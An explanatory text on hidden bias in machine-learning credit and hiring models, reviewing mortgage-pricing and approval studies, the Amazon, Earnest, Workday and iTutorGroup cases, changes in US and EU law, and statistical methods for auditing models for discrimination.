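In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) compare traditional and machine-learning models of default on US mortgages. They use a curve to illustrate one reason better prediction can help some groups more than others. A simple model fits a straight line to the relationship between a feature and the risk of default, while a flexible model can follow a bend.

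Suppose the true risk is 1, 4 or 9 per cent for people with a debt burden of 1, 2 or 3. Everyone in group A has a burden of 2. Group B is the same size and has the same average burden, but half its members have a burden of 1 and half a burden of 3.

| Debt burden | Who has it | Risk predicted by the best straight line | Risk predicted by a flexible model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Half of B | 0.5% | 1% |
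| 2 | All of A | 4.5% | 4% |
| 3 | Half of B | 8.5% | 9% |

When the lender switches to the flexible model, everyone in group A looks safer and everyone in group B looks riskier. The new predictions are correct, and the old ones had understated group B's risk. A flexible model could also produce unequal gains by inferring people's race from other features, as in the example of many weak proxies, but Fuster and colleagues put more emphasis on flexibility.

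In the mortgage data, machine learning improved prediction for every group, but Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from it. Fuster and colleagues then simulated how lenders would respond. In the simulation, which they describe in a VoxEU column, machine learning helped disadvantaged groups get mortgages but widened the differences in interest rates among those who got them.

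Albanesi and Vamossy's results partly agree with those of Fuster and colleagues, although Albanesi and Vamossy present them as a contrast to that study's pessimistic findings. Across all consumers, their model moved people in mostly Black or Hispanic ZIP codes up the ranking by an average of one percentile, worth about 5.5 points on a credit score. Among people with mortgages, the sample closest to the one Fuster and colleagues used, they could observe race directly, and the model moved Black and Hispanic borrowers down by about one percentile relative to others. A new model may therefore help minority consumers in general while slightly hurting those who already have mortgages.

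### Whether borrowers of equal risk pay equal prices

Lenders could also treat people with the same score differently. The best-known study of loan prices is *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022). It relies on how Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies, price the risk of the mortgages they guarantee. They charge the lender a fee that depends on things like the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. In return, they cover most of the loss if the borrower defaults. The lender then has little risk-related reason to charge different rates to two borrowers in the same fee category, though it might still charge more to people who seem unlikely to shop around.

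In a 2019 draft, Bartlett and colleagues estimated that Latinx and African-American borrowers paid 7.9 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) more in interest on loans to buy a home and 3.6 more on refinancing. On a 30-year loan of $200,000 at about 4 per cent, that adds roughly $9 and $4 a month, respectively. The published version puts the total cost to minority borrowers at more than $450 million a year.

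The findings on algorithms became less favourable between the two versions. The draft reported less price discrimination by algorithmic lenders and suggested that removing face-to-face contact could reduce such discrimination. In the published version, fintech lenders' disparities were similar to other lenders' on mortgages guaranteed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. They were smaller only on some loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), a government agency that mainly serves borrowers with small deposits or low credit scores.

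The price gap may be smaller than it looks. Borrowers can pay an upfront fee, known as discount points, for a lower rate. Bhutta and Hizmo have argued from FHA loans that groups differ in how often they do this, which could make one group's rates higher without making its loans more expensive overall. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2025) found unexplained rate gaps of only 1 basis point for Black borrowers and 2 for Hispanic borrowers in data from 2018 and 2019. Both groups also paid slightly higher upfront fees, by about $40 and $80 respectively on a $200,000 loan, so discount points do not explain these gaps.

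### Human decisions and automated recommendations

Estimates of discrimination in loan refusals have changed. The 2019 draft by Bartlett and colleagues estimated that discrimination caused between 740,000 and 1.3 million rejections of minority applicants from 2009 to 2015, and found no discrimination in fintech lenders' approvals. The published article estimates a gap in refusals of 7 to 10 percentage points, but Bhutta and colleagues object that this estimate does not account for credit scores and other key information that lenders use.

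Bhutta and colleagues had that information for nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019, along with an automated underwriting system's recommendation on each one. These systems, run by Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the FHA, predict default without using race or neighbourhood, and lenders can overrule them. Lenders refused about 18 per cent of Black applicants and 8 per cent of White applicants. The next table gives the gap in refusals, relative to White applicants, as the researchers added controls.

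| What the comparison holds equal | Black applicants | Hispanic applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 points | 3.1 points |
| The automated recommendation | 4.3 points | 2 points |
| Also credit score, debts, income, loan size, lender and location | 2 points | 1 point |

If every lender had followed the automated systems' race-blind recommendations, the gap between Black and White applicants would still have been about 9 points, because the files the systems assessed already differed.

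Lenders were more likely to overrule a favourable automated recommendation for minority applicants, and more likely to overrule an unfavourable one for White applicants. The cause could be prejudice, or lenders could know something that is missing from the researchers' data. To find out, the researchers looked for unexplained gaps in the automated recommendations themselves. The systems cannot use race, so such a gap must come from risk factors missing from the researchers' data, such as savings. The gap was 1.5 points for Black applicants and almost zero for Hispanic and Asian applicants.

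They also compared the 100 largest lenders. Those that were strictest with White applicants had the largest unexplained gaps for minority applicants, and the least strict had gaps near zero. One would expect this if strict lenders applied tougher standards to everyone on factors the data do not record. The evidence is indirect, but it suggests that the 2-point gap overstates disparate treatment of Black applicants. Even if the whole gap were due to discrimination, discrimination would account for only about one in nine refusals of Black applicants. Munnell and colleagues found a gap of about 8 points for Black and Hispanic applicants in a similar study of lending in the early 1990s.

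The researchers dropped applications that had no credit score or that the applicant had withdrawn or left incomplete, so the study provides less evidence about people who never received a decision. A separate survey of borrowers found some evidence that lenders gave minority customers worse service, such as more delays in closing the loan.

### Controls that carry past discrimination

Much of this dispute is about which factors to hold equal when comparing groups. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for loans. In group A, 800 have high credit scores and 200 have low ones. In group B, 500 have high scores and 500 have low ones. The lender refuses 5 per cent of high scorers and 25 per cent of low scorers, whichever group they belong to. It therefore refuses 90 people from A and 150 from B, a gap of 6 percentage points that disappears when an analyst controls for credit scores.

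Suppose that 200 of B's low scorers have thin files because earlier lenders turned them away unfairly, and that they would repay as reliably as people with high scores. With accurate scores, the lender would refuse 10 of them instead of 50, and the gap would shrink to 2 points. The other 4 points come from past discrimination, but the analyst attributes all 6 to recorded risk.

Alternatively, suppose past employers underpaid the same 200 people, who now miss payments more often because they have less money. Their low scores are then accurate, but the 4 points still come from discrimination. The analyst's calculation is the same in both cases, so the analyst cannot use it to distinguish a misleading record from a real risk that injustice created.

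Repayment data can help separate the two. If the scores are misleading, then among low scorers who get loans, those from B should default less often than those from A. But Blattner and Nelson showed by simulation that two groups can have different default rates at the same score even when the scores are unbiased, if the scores are noisy and the groups differ in average risk.

A control can also hide the lender's own conduct. If loan officers did less to help minority applicants document their income, those applicants would look more indebted on paper, and controlling for debt relative to income would make the lender seem fair. Bhutta and colleagues checked for this in a survey and found that minority buyers were no more likely than White buyers to report a higher income than the lender had recorded.

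Leaving out controls causes the opposite error. *Persistent Racial Disparities in U.S. Home Mortgage Lending* (2025) reports that approval rates were 21.1 percentage points lower for Black applicants, after matching on income, loan amount, location and other factors. It uses federal mortgage data from 2007 to 2016, which did not include credit scores. Its years and samples differ from those in the study by Bhutta and colleagues, but a gap measured without credit scores is weak evidence that lenders or their algorithms treated similar applicants differently.

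The controls that Bhutta and colleagues used are appropriate for testing whether lenders treat people with the same file alike. They do not show whether the file summarises the person fairly, and the researchers acknowledge that discrimination elsewhere may have shaped it. Their results imply that stricter enforcement against disparate treatment would do little to narrow the gap in refusals, though better credit data might do more.

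### Loans that carried no risk of default

The problem of controls is much smaller for loans where the lender has no reason to care about default. *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (Howell, Kuchler and colleagues, 2024) studied the Paycheck Protection Program, which supported small US businesses during the COVID-19 pandemic. The government guaranteed the loans in full and fixed their terms, but private lenders chose which applications to process first. Credit risk therefore could not justify favouring one business over another.

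The researchers predicted business owners' race from their names and locations for 4.2 million loans. Fintech lenders, which had automated the most, made 17.4 per cent of all loans but 53.6 per cent of loans to Black-owned businesses. Much of this gap was due to cost and geography, because automation made small loans worthwhile and let lenders serve areas without bank branches, both of which helped Black-owned businesses. Black-owned businesses were 40 percentage points more likely than others to borrow from a fintech lender before accounting for such differences, and 12.1 points more likely afterwards.

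Black business owners' own preference for fintech lenders is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Lendio, an online marketplace, sent about 280,000 applications to lenders almost at random, and applicants could not choose where theirs went. Fintech lenders were equally likely to lend to Black-owned businesses and others, while conventional lenders were 3.9 percentage points less likely to lend to Black-owned businesses.

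The second comparison covered small banks that began using outside software to process applications. Black-owned businesses had received 4.4 per cent of these banks' loans. Automation raised that share by 6 percentage points compared with similar banks that did not automate, or by 4.3 points after allowing for the characteristics of the businesses and loans. The effect was larger in places with more racial hostility, as measured by indicators such as racist internet searches, which suggests that automation left less room for staff to discriminate.

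This is some of the best evidence that automation can reduce human bias in lending. But the software handled tasks such as checking payroll records and did not predict who would repay. A lender that automates its paperwork while still relying on credit scores may remove some of its staff's bias, but this won't add any information to its applicants' thin credit files.

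## Case reports: Amazon, Earnest and Workday

Statistics on applicants and borrowers seldom show what happened inside an organisation while it was building a model. Reporters, regulators and courts can sometimes find out by talking to staff or obtaining internal messages. Their cases are a poor guide to how common bias is, because tools that work well rarely attract news coverage or lawsuits. The evidence also varies in strength. The Amazon recruiting tool case relies on anonymous sources, the case of the student lender Earnest comes from a state investigation that ended in a settlement, and the case of the software company Workday comes from a lawsuit that has not reached trial.

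### Amazon's recruiting tool

The public knows about Amazon's tool mainly through Dastin's *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), a Reuters report that relied on five people familiar with the project. In 2014 a team at Amazon began building programs that read résumés and rated each candidate from one to five stars. The models learned from ten years of résumés sent to the company, most of them from men. By 2015 Amazon had realised that the ratings for software developers and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral.

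The tool marked down résumés that included the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two all-women's colleges. It favoured verbs that appeared more often on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon edited the programs to treat the known terms as neutral, but Dastin's sources said the models might still discriminate in other ways. The team had taught each model about 50,000 terms, and few reviewers would think to check those less obvious than "women's", such as "executed".

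A shortage of women in the data might not be enough to cause the bias, though people often explain it that way. Suppose 900 men and 100 women applied, the company hired 10 per cent of each group, and the word "women's" appeared on a fifth of the women's résumés and none of the men's. The word would then appear on 2 of the 100 successful résumés and 18 of the 900 unsuccessful ones, which is 2 per cent of each. Penalising it would not help a model predict who was hired.

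A model could learn to penalise the word "women's" if the company had hired women at a lower rate than men. It could also learn the penalty by comparing successful applicants with the general population instead of with rejected applicants. If half the population are women, the word would appear on 10 per cent of the population's résumés but only 2 per cent of the successful ones, so the model would count it against an applicant. Pymetrics's hiring models relied on a similar comparison. Dastin does not report what labels Amazon used, so the case doesn't show whether the company's past decisions were biased.

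Accounts of why the project ended also differ. Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool* attributes the decision to Amazon's inability to ensure that the tool would not learn new forms of discrimination. Dastin's sources described a broader failure, in which the tool often recommended unqualified people, its results were almost random, and executives lost hope in it. Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017. Bias may have contributed, but a tool that could not identify good candidates of either sex would probably have failed anyway.

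The sources said recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon told Reuters that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had seen its recommendations. It declined to comment on the tool's problems, but said it was committed to diversity and equality. It is well established that Amazon built and dropped such a tool, but the details of the bias depend on anonymous sources, and there is no public evidence that any woman lost a job because of it. Amazon's staff found the problem themselves, about a year into the project, by examining what the models did.

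### Earnest's policies and its practice

Earnest Operations makes and refinances student loans. In July 2025 it agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to resolve claims that its lending models and practices could harm Black, Hispanic and non-citizen borrowers, according to *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025). The office's settlement with Earnest, *Assurance of Discontinuance*, details the allegations. Earnest denies them and denies breaking any law. It settled to avoid the uncertainty of litigation, so no court has tested the state's evidence.

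Earnest's models scored applicants and recommended whether to lend and at what rate. Under the company's written policy, any exception to a recommendation needed approval from a senior credit officer or a credit committee. According to the state, underwriters could in practice override either recommendation on their own judgement until 2018. They had a five-page list of factors to consider but no guidance on how to balance them. An underwriter could give a discount to someone with a job at a top law firm even if the model's score called for a higher rate. Earnest had no written standards for overrides and no regular way of recording them.

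The state says that some applicants with similar finances got different results. It also says that staff discussed individual underwriters' biases in internal messages. If so, some staff had noticed the problem, even though it appeared nowhere in the company's policies.

The allegation most relevant to hidden bias concerns a later model, for the new student loans that Earnest began offering in 2019 in addition to refinancing old ones. The state alleges that Earnest designed this model, at least in part, to replicate its earlier refinancing decisions. Earnest would have had no repayment records for the new loans, which might explain why it would use past decisions. But those decisions would have included overrides from the years when underwriters could make them freely. The model could therefore have passed the effects of those overrides on to applicants in 2019, even though Earnest had ended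 the practice in 2018.

#### The college default rate

The refinancing model was a scorecard: people chose its variables and weights based on what they thought would predict default. Until September 2017, one variable was the Cohort Default Rate, a US government measure of how often a college's former students default on their loans. The state alleges that this variable made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than White applicants to be refused or get worse terms.

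The rate describes the applicant's college rather than the applicant. If two nurses have the same salary, debts and payment history, but 12 per cent of borrowers from the first nurse's college default and only 4 per cent from the second's, the first nurse gets a lower score. A lender might argue that the rate still helps to predict default among people whose finances look the same, but the settlement contains no figures that would confirm or refute this. It also omits the number of people affected and the approval rates for each group, so nobody can calculate an impact ratio from it.

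#### The missing certifications

To catch such problems, Earnest required staff to certify to the compliance officer that a new underwriting criterion met the company's fair-lending policy before they adopted it. The state alleges that the officer never received a written certification and that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact. These claims are simpler than the one about college default rates because they depend on whether certain documents exist, not on a statistical analysis.

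Earnest's records of why it refused applicants were allegedly unreliable too. Lenders must give applicants the reasons for a refusal. Earnest's employees chose the reasons from a drop-down menu, and some versions of the menu left out educational variables that the models used. When the true reason was missing, employees picked another. Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons, but the model sometimes failed, and an employee then had to explain the refusal without knowing its cause. An auditor who relied on these records could have concluded that education played no part.

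The last allegation concerns a rule that was not learned from data. Until June 2023, Earnest automatically refused applicants who were neither US citizens nor green card holders (permanent residents), before considering whether they could repay.

The settlement addresses each allegation with a specific control.

| Allegation | What Earnest agreed to do |
|---|---|
| It did not test its models | Test models and automatic refusal rules every year, and after events such as a model update or a credible complaint from staff |
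| The college default rate disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants | Stop using that rate, and the rank of an applicant's college, in any model |
| It refused people without a green card | Drop the rule, and ensure that no model replicates it |
| Underwriters overrode scores without standards | Train underwriters in the law, review their decisions every year, control overrides and document every decision |
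| Staff ignored its fair-lending procedure | Appoint an oversight team with a named head, and let employees report concerns without reprisal |
| It gave inaccurate reasons for refusals | Use interpretable models and check that each notice gives the real reason |

Earnest must also keep an inventory of its models and their training data. For each application, it must store the features, the prediction, how staff used the prediction and, if it made the loan, whether the borrower fell behind on payments. It must report to the state every year for three years after its first compliance report. The requirement that no model replicate the green-card rule makes sense, because a model trained on old refusals could learn the rule even after the company had deleted it.

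Annual testing will be harder than it sounds, because Earnest is generally not allowed to ask student borrowers about their race and will probably have to estimate it, for instance from names and addresses.

### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells recruitment software to other employers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued it in February 2023. Mobley says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 without getting one. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m. Hewlett Packard turned him down for a role whose requirements, he says, matched the work he was already doing there as a contractor.

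Mobley alleges that Workday's tools learned from biased training data, in particular data on employers' existing staff, and so favoured people who resembled those staff. Workday disputes this, as Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*. Mobley's résumé lists his degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men, and his graduation year, 1995. The college could act as a proxy for race, and the year as a proxy for age.

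Part of the complaint concerns pymetrics, the vendor whose records showed adverse impact in some positions. Mobley alleges that a Workday feature called Assessment Connector brought pymetrics tests into the screening. Workday's lawyers said the feature only connects employers to other companies' AI. The pymetrics records are not evidence about the tools Workday built itself.

#### Why a vendor can be a defendant

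Workday first argued that a software company is not an employer. Judge Rita Lin rejected this defence in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (July 2024), because US employment law also covers an employer's agents. If employers hand the job of rejecting applicants to Workday's tools, as Mobley alleges, Workday can be liable as their agent.

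At the hearing, Lin asked about a hypothetical vendor that sells employers a tool, knowing but not telling them that it screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer accepted that the employers would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin reasoned that nobody would be liable unless the vendor could be held liable as an agent.

Lin dismissed the claim that Workday itself had discriminated on purpose. Mobley argued that the company knew its tools had discriminatory effects, but under the precedents Lin applied, knowing about an effect is not the same as intending it. Lin allowed the disparate impact claims to proceed, relying on the number and timing of the rejections, the allegations about training data, and the research on biased algorithms that the complaint cited. The complaint also cited an account of Amazon's abandoned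 tool, which came from anonymous sources and helped make the claim against Workday plausible.

#### What the rulings have decided

At this early stage, a judge must assume the alleged facts are true and decide whether they would support a claim. The later rulings also addressed who can sue and under which laws.

| Date | Decision or filing | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Lin refuses to dismiss the disparate-impact claims | The case continues, without the claims of intentional discrimination |
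| May 2025 | Lin provisionally allows a collective action on age | Applicants aged 40 and over can join |
| March 2026 | Lin rules that federal age law protects job applicants against disparate impact | The age claims continue |
| June 2026 | Lin refuses to dismiss claims under California law | Applicants from other states can use California law |
| July 2026 | Lin refuses Workday an immediate appeal against the March ruling | The ruling stands for now |
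| November 2026 | Workday asks Lin to break up the collective and refuse wider class actions | Hearing on 9 March 2027 |

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) applies to applicants whom Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend. Judge Lin found that they shared a central question, whether the system disadvantages older applicants. The standard of proof was low, and the immediate effect was only to notify people that they could join the case. Workday had objected that the group might contain hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that the breadth of the alleged discrimination was no reason to leave its possible victims uninformed.

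In June 2026 Workday argued that California's employment law should not cover people who live elsewhere. Lin disagreed because the company allegedly designs and runs its tools at its California headquarters, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. Lin also let one plaintiff argue that the tools can infer illness from signs such as medical leave. A gap in someone's work history could therefore be a proxy for disability, as it can be for sex. But Lin dismissed another plaintiff's claim of bias against Asian Americans because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it.

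#### Workday's defence on the facts

Workday told HR Dive that the claims are false. It said that its tools consider only qualifications, that customers stay in control of hiring, and that it tests its products for harm to protected groups. Even if the tools consider only qualifications, they could still discriminate, because qualifications can act as proxies for protected traits. Whether customers stay in control depends on what recruiters do with the scores. People in the University of Washington experiment largely followed a moderately biased model, but they were not using Workday's software.

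Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the more specific objections raised in the November 2026 filings. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of them, because each employer decides whether to switch the features on. It also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the plaintiffs had not obtained data on it, and offered no opinion on what caused the rejections.

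These objections expose a weakness in the plaintiffs' evidence. According to figures the plaintiffs cite, employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. A person with that chance each time would be very unlucky to be rejected 100 times in a row, but many jobs are harder to get. Even without discrimination, someone with a 2 per cent chance at each job would have a 13 per cent chance of 100 straight rejections (0.98^100 = 0.13). Long runs of rejection are therefore common among people who apply for many competitive jobs, and people who have had one are the most likely to sue.

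Workday also points out that applicants described the same results, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. This makes a rejection weaker evidence that the AI was responsible, but the comparison would not reveal a moderate bias. Suppose a feature reduced older applicants' chance of an offer from 4 to 3 per cent and left younger applicants' chance at 4. The impact ratio would be 0.75, below the four-fifths threshold. Yet older applicants would be rejected or hear nothing 97 per cent of the time instead of 96, and few would notice the difference.

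Comparing the scores that the tools gave to older and younger applicants with similar qualifications would provide better evidence. Lin suggested in 2025 that the parties could use graduation years in place of missing ages when identifying people to notify. Analysts could also use graduation years to check whether a model discriminated by age, even though the model might have used them to do so.

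As of early December 2026, no court has found that Workday's tools are biased. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that if Lin breaks up the collective after the hearing in March, its members would have to sue individually.

### iTutorGroup's age limit

Commentators often discuss Workday's case alongside that of iTutorGroup, which hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China. In 2022 the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) alleged that the company had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The EEOC said the software had turned away more than 200 qualified people. One of them reapplied with a later date of birth and an otherwise identical application, and got an interview. The company settled in 2023 for $365,000 without admitting wrongdoing.

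If the allegation is true, someone entered the age limits by hand, and the software did not learn them from data. Deleting dates of birth would have stopped it from applying them. The applicant's second attempt was in effect a matched-application test. A single pair was persuasive because a fixed rule produces the same result every time. A learned bias that changes a few decisions in a hundred would take thousands of pairs to detect.

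The difference also affects who is responsible. In 2024, Lin gave a similar example of an employer that sorts applicants by age in a spreadsheet and rejects everyone over 40. The spreadsheet's maker would not be liable, because its product played no part in deciding whom to hire.

### The law on unintended discrimination

US law deals with hidden bias mainly through disparate impact, because an organisation cannot have intended a bias it does not know about. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact claims in employment in 1971, and Congress wrote them into the Civil Rights Act in 1991.

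On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact law and to eliminate its use as far as possible. The order presents the doctrine as a threat to equal treatment. According to the order, a difference in outcomes creates a nearly insurmountable presumption of discrimination even where nobody intended to discriminate, so employers feel obliged to consider race and balance their workforces by race to avoid being sued.

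Supporters reply that the doctrine does not require equal outcomes, because it allows practices that have a good justification. Without the doctrine, they argue, an employer could keep using a biased model indefinitely as long as nobody intended the bias. Lin's ruling on intent illustrates their concern. Under a law that prohibited only disparate treatment, a company could measure the harm its model did to a group and leave the model unchanged without violating the law.

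Both sides are partly right about models. It is often impossible to tell what caused a gap from the gap alone, so a law that treated every gap as discrimination would lead to many mistakes. Some corrections also require a model to take account of race or sex, but Earnest could remove the college default rate, and the health-care software's makers could change its target, without treating anyone differently because of race.

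The EEOC had supported Mobley's case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). Federal agencies have now largely withdrawn from such claims. Private plaintiffs like Mobley can still bring them because an executive order cannot repeal a statute, but they have to find the data and pay the experts themselves.

#### The new credit rule

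The change in lending goes further. Under a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rule in force since 21 July 2026, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act no longer supports claims of disparate impact. The Bureau relies mainly on the Act's wording, which forbids discrimination against an applicant "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics but lacks the phrases about the effects of a practice that led the Supreme Court to recognise disparate impact under other laws. The Bureau also shares the executive order's concern that liability for disparate impact would lead lenders to use race to balance their results.

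Opponents point out that regulators had applied an effects test to credit since the 1970s, and that members of Congress endorsed the test in committee reports when they expanded the Act in 1976. They also argue that the rule removes protection just as lenders adopt models whose workings nobody fully understands. Courts may side with the opponents, because since 2024 courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute.

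Lenders still may not deliberately use a neutral-looking criterion as a substitute for race, but that ban would not cover a proxy that a model learned without anyone's knowledge. Mortgage borrowers can also turn to the Fair Housing Act, under which the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims in 2015, but federal law has no such alternative for student loans like Earnest's. Massachusetts based part of its claim about the college default rate on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and could not use that argument against conduct that the new rule covers. The state also alleged a breach of its own consumer protection law, which the rule does not repeal.

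#### State law

State law has therefore become more important. In 2024 the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office advised that existing discrimination and consumer protection laws apply to AI. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect and from using ZIP codes as a proxy for protected groups. A Connecticut law in force since 1 October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence against a discrimination claim, according to Mills. Business groups object that national companies have to follow different rules in different states. Supporters of state laws answer that the federal government has left a gap.

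#### The European Union

European law already prohibits indirect discrimination, which resembles disparate impact. The EU's AI Act adds duties that apply before anyone has suffered harm. It classes most systems for recruitment and for assessing people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Under Article 10, providers of these systems must examine the training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, paying particular attention to feedback loops, and take steps to prevent and reduce those biases. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.

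The Act also allows providers to use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where they strictly need it to detect and correct bias. This partly solves Earnest's problem of having to test for a disparity without knowing anyone's race.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in hiring and credit. The European Commission argued that companies could not comply properly before the technical standards were ready. Civil-society groups objected that the delay leaves people exposed to systems the EU has already judged high-risk. The delay also exempts more systems, because the duties do not apply to a model that a private employer or lender is already using by the new date until someone significantly changes its design.

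## How hidden bias is detected

An organisation can look for hidden bias in its training data, in its decisions and in the model itself. It should start with the data, because many of the later tests compare the model's output with a record of the right answers. If that record is biased, a discriminatory model can pass those tests.

### Tracing and checking the labels

An auditor first needs to find out who produced each label, what they could see, what rule they followed and whether they had already seen a model's recommendation. This requires no statistics and can answer questions that statistics can't. Of the two imaginary firms that each hired 50 men and 30 women, one had biased managers and the other had a rule about unbroken employment. An auditor could find that rule in the second firm's hiring manual. But staff may not follow the manual, as allegedly happened at Earnest, so the auditor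 also has to ask them what rule they used.

The auditor can then ask experienced reviewers to relabel a sample of old applications without seeing the original decision or the applicant's group. In the hiring example, the biased screeners rejected 550 people from group A, including 50 who were suited to the job, and 650 from group B, including 150 who were suited. If reviewers reread 100 rejected applications from each group and judged them correctly, they would find about 9 wrongful rejections in group A and 23 in group B.

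This only works if the reviewers judge better than the screeners did. The reviewers might share the screeners' prejudice, or guess an applicant's group from a college or a turn of phrase. Hiding the group can even be a mistake. For example, annotators marked fewer tweets in African American English as offensive when Sap and colleagues told them about the dialect.

Comparing labels with later outcomes can also reveal bias. If women whom interviewers rated 3 out of 5 go on to perform as well as men rated 4, the ratings probably understate women's ability. The researchers who studied the health-care software similarly compared patients' scores with their later medical records. The later outcome has to be more trustworthy than the label, which rules out performance reviews by the same biased managers. Organisations also have later outcomes only for the people they accepted.

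An auditor can check who is missing from the training data by counting each group at every stage, from starting an application to having an outcome recorded. Suppose women make up 40 per cent of applicants but 15 per cent of the records with an outcome. A model trained on those records has learned mostly from men, and from the women whom earlier decision-makers favoured. The count does not show how the missing women would have done.

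### Testing for proxies

A proxy test measures how well the features a model is permitted to use predict group membership. The auditor trains a second model to predict each person's group from those features. Accuracy can mislead when one group is much larger than the other, so the AUC is a better measure. If the groups are women and men, the AUC is the chance that the second model gives a randomly chosen woman a higher probability of being a woman than it gives a randomly chosen man. An AUC of 0.5 means the second model does no better than chance.

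US lenders usually look for proxies one feature at a time. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators about how lenders test for discrimination. Reviewers typically ask whether a feature has an intuitive link to creditworthiness and how strongly it correlates with a protected characteristic. Many lenders sort features into green, yellow and red lists and bar the red ones from their models. This approach would catch a ZIP code, but not the 101 weak features that together identified almost everyone's group.

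A high AUC shows that the features contain information about group membership, but not that the main model uses it. To check whether it does, the auditor can repeat the test among equally qualified people, with the model's score as the only input. In the school sport example, 80 per cent of suited people in A and 20 per cent of those in B had the higher score. If an auditor took one suited person from each group, guessed that the higher scorer came from A, and tossed a coin for ties, the guess would be right 80 per cent of the time. If the model had ignored group membership, the figure would be 50 per cent. The auditor needs to know who is suited, though, and the labels may be wrong about that.

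### Whether a gap in selection could be chance

The impact ratio measures how large a gap is, but not whether it could easily be luck. The usual test for that is the two-sample z-test. If a tool selected a share p₁ of n₁ people in one group and p₂ of n₂ in another, and p is the share it selected overall, then

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)).

The denominator is the typical size of the gap that chance would produce if both groups were equally likely to be selected. By convention, a gap is statistically significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which would happen by chance about 5 per cent of the time.

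Suppose a tool selects 60 of 200 men and 22 of 100 women. The selection rates are 0.30 and 0.22, so the impact ratio is 0.73, which fails the four-fifths rule. The overall rate is 82 / 300 = 0.273. The standard error of the difference is √(0.273 × 0.727 × 0.015) = 0.055, so z = 0.08 / 0.055, or about 1.5, and the gap could easily be due to chance. With ten times as many people and the same rates, z is about 4.6, and the gap can no longer plausibly be explained by chance.

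| Selected from the first group | Selected from the second group | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 200 | 22 of 100 | 0.73 | 1.5 |
| 600 of 2,000 | 220 of 1,000 | 0.73 | 4.6 |
| 9,900 of 10,000 | 9,800 of 10,000 | 0.99 | 5.8 |

The last row shows the lender that approves 99 per cent of one group and 98 per cent of the other. The gap is almost certainly real even though the impact ratio is close to 1, so an auditor needs both figures.

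A low z does not show that the tool is unbiased. If the true rates were 30 and 22 per cent, a test on 200 men and 100 women would miss the gap about 70 per cent of the time. Small employers can therefore discriminate for years without producing a significant result. At a large employer, an auditor who tests 100 unbiased jobs separately should expect about five false alarms. Merging the jobs into one test avoids this but can hide real disparities, as happened with the pymetrics records. The same test works on relabelled applications. Finding 9 mistakes in 100 rejections from one group and 23 in 100 from the other gives a z of 2.7, so rereading 200 rejected applications could be enough to reveal bias in the screeners' decisions.

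According to the people Black and colleagues interviewed, regulators never told lenders exactly which measures to use, and practice varies widely. One institution compares a model's predicted default rates for each group with the group's past default rates, and treats the model as low-risk if it does not widen the gap between groups. This check cannot detect bias in the past rates. If a group defaulted more often because lenders charged it more, it would look riskier indefinitely.

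### Why error rates can look fair

Selection rates don't show which applicants were qualified, so many auditors compare error rates, such as the share of qualified applicants from each group whom the model rejects. This is a better measure of fairness if the auditor knows who was qualified. But if the auditor has only the labels to go by, and the labels are biased, the comparison can make a biased model look fair or a fair one look biased.

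Take the biased screeners again, and two models. One copies the screeners perfectly. The other correctly identifies all 500 suited people in each group.

| Model | Errors, judged by the screeners' labels | Errors, judged by true suitability |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the screeners | None in either group | Rejects 10% of suited people in A and 30% in B |
| Correct | Accepts 9% of A's "unsuitable" people and 23% of B's | None in either group |

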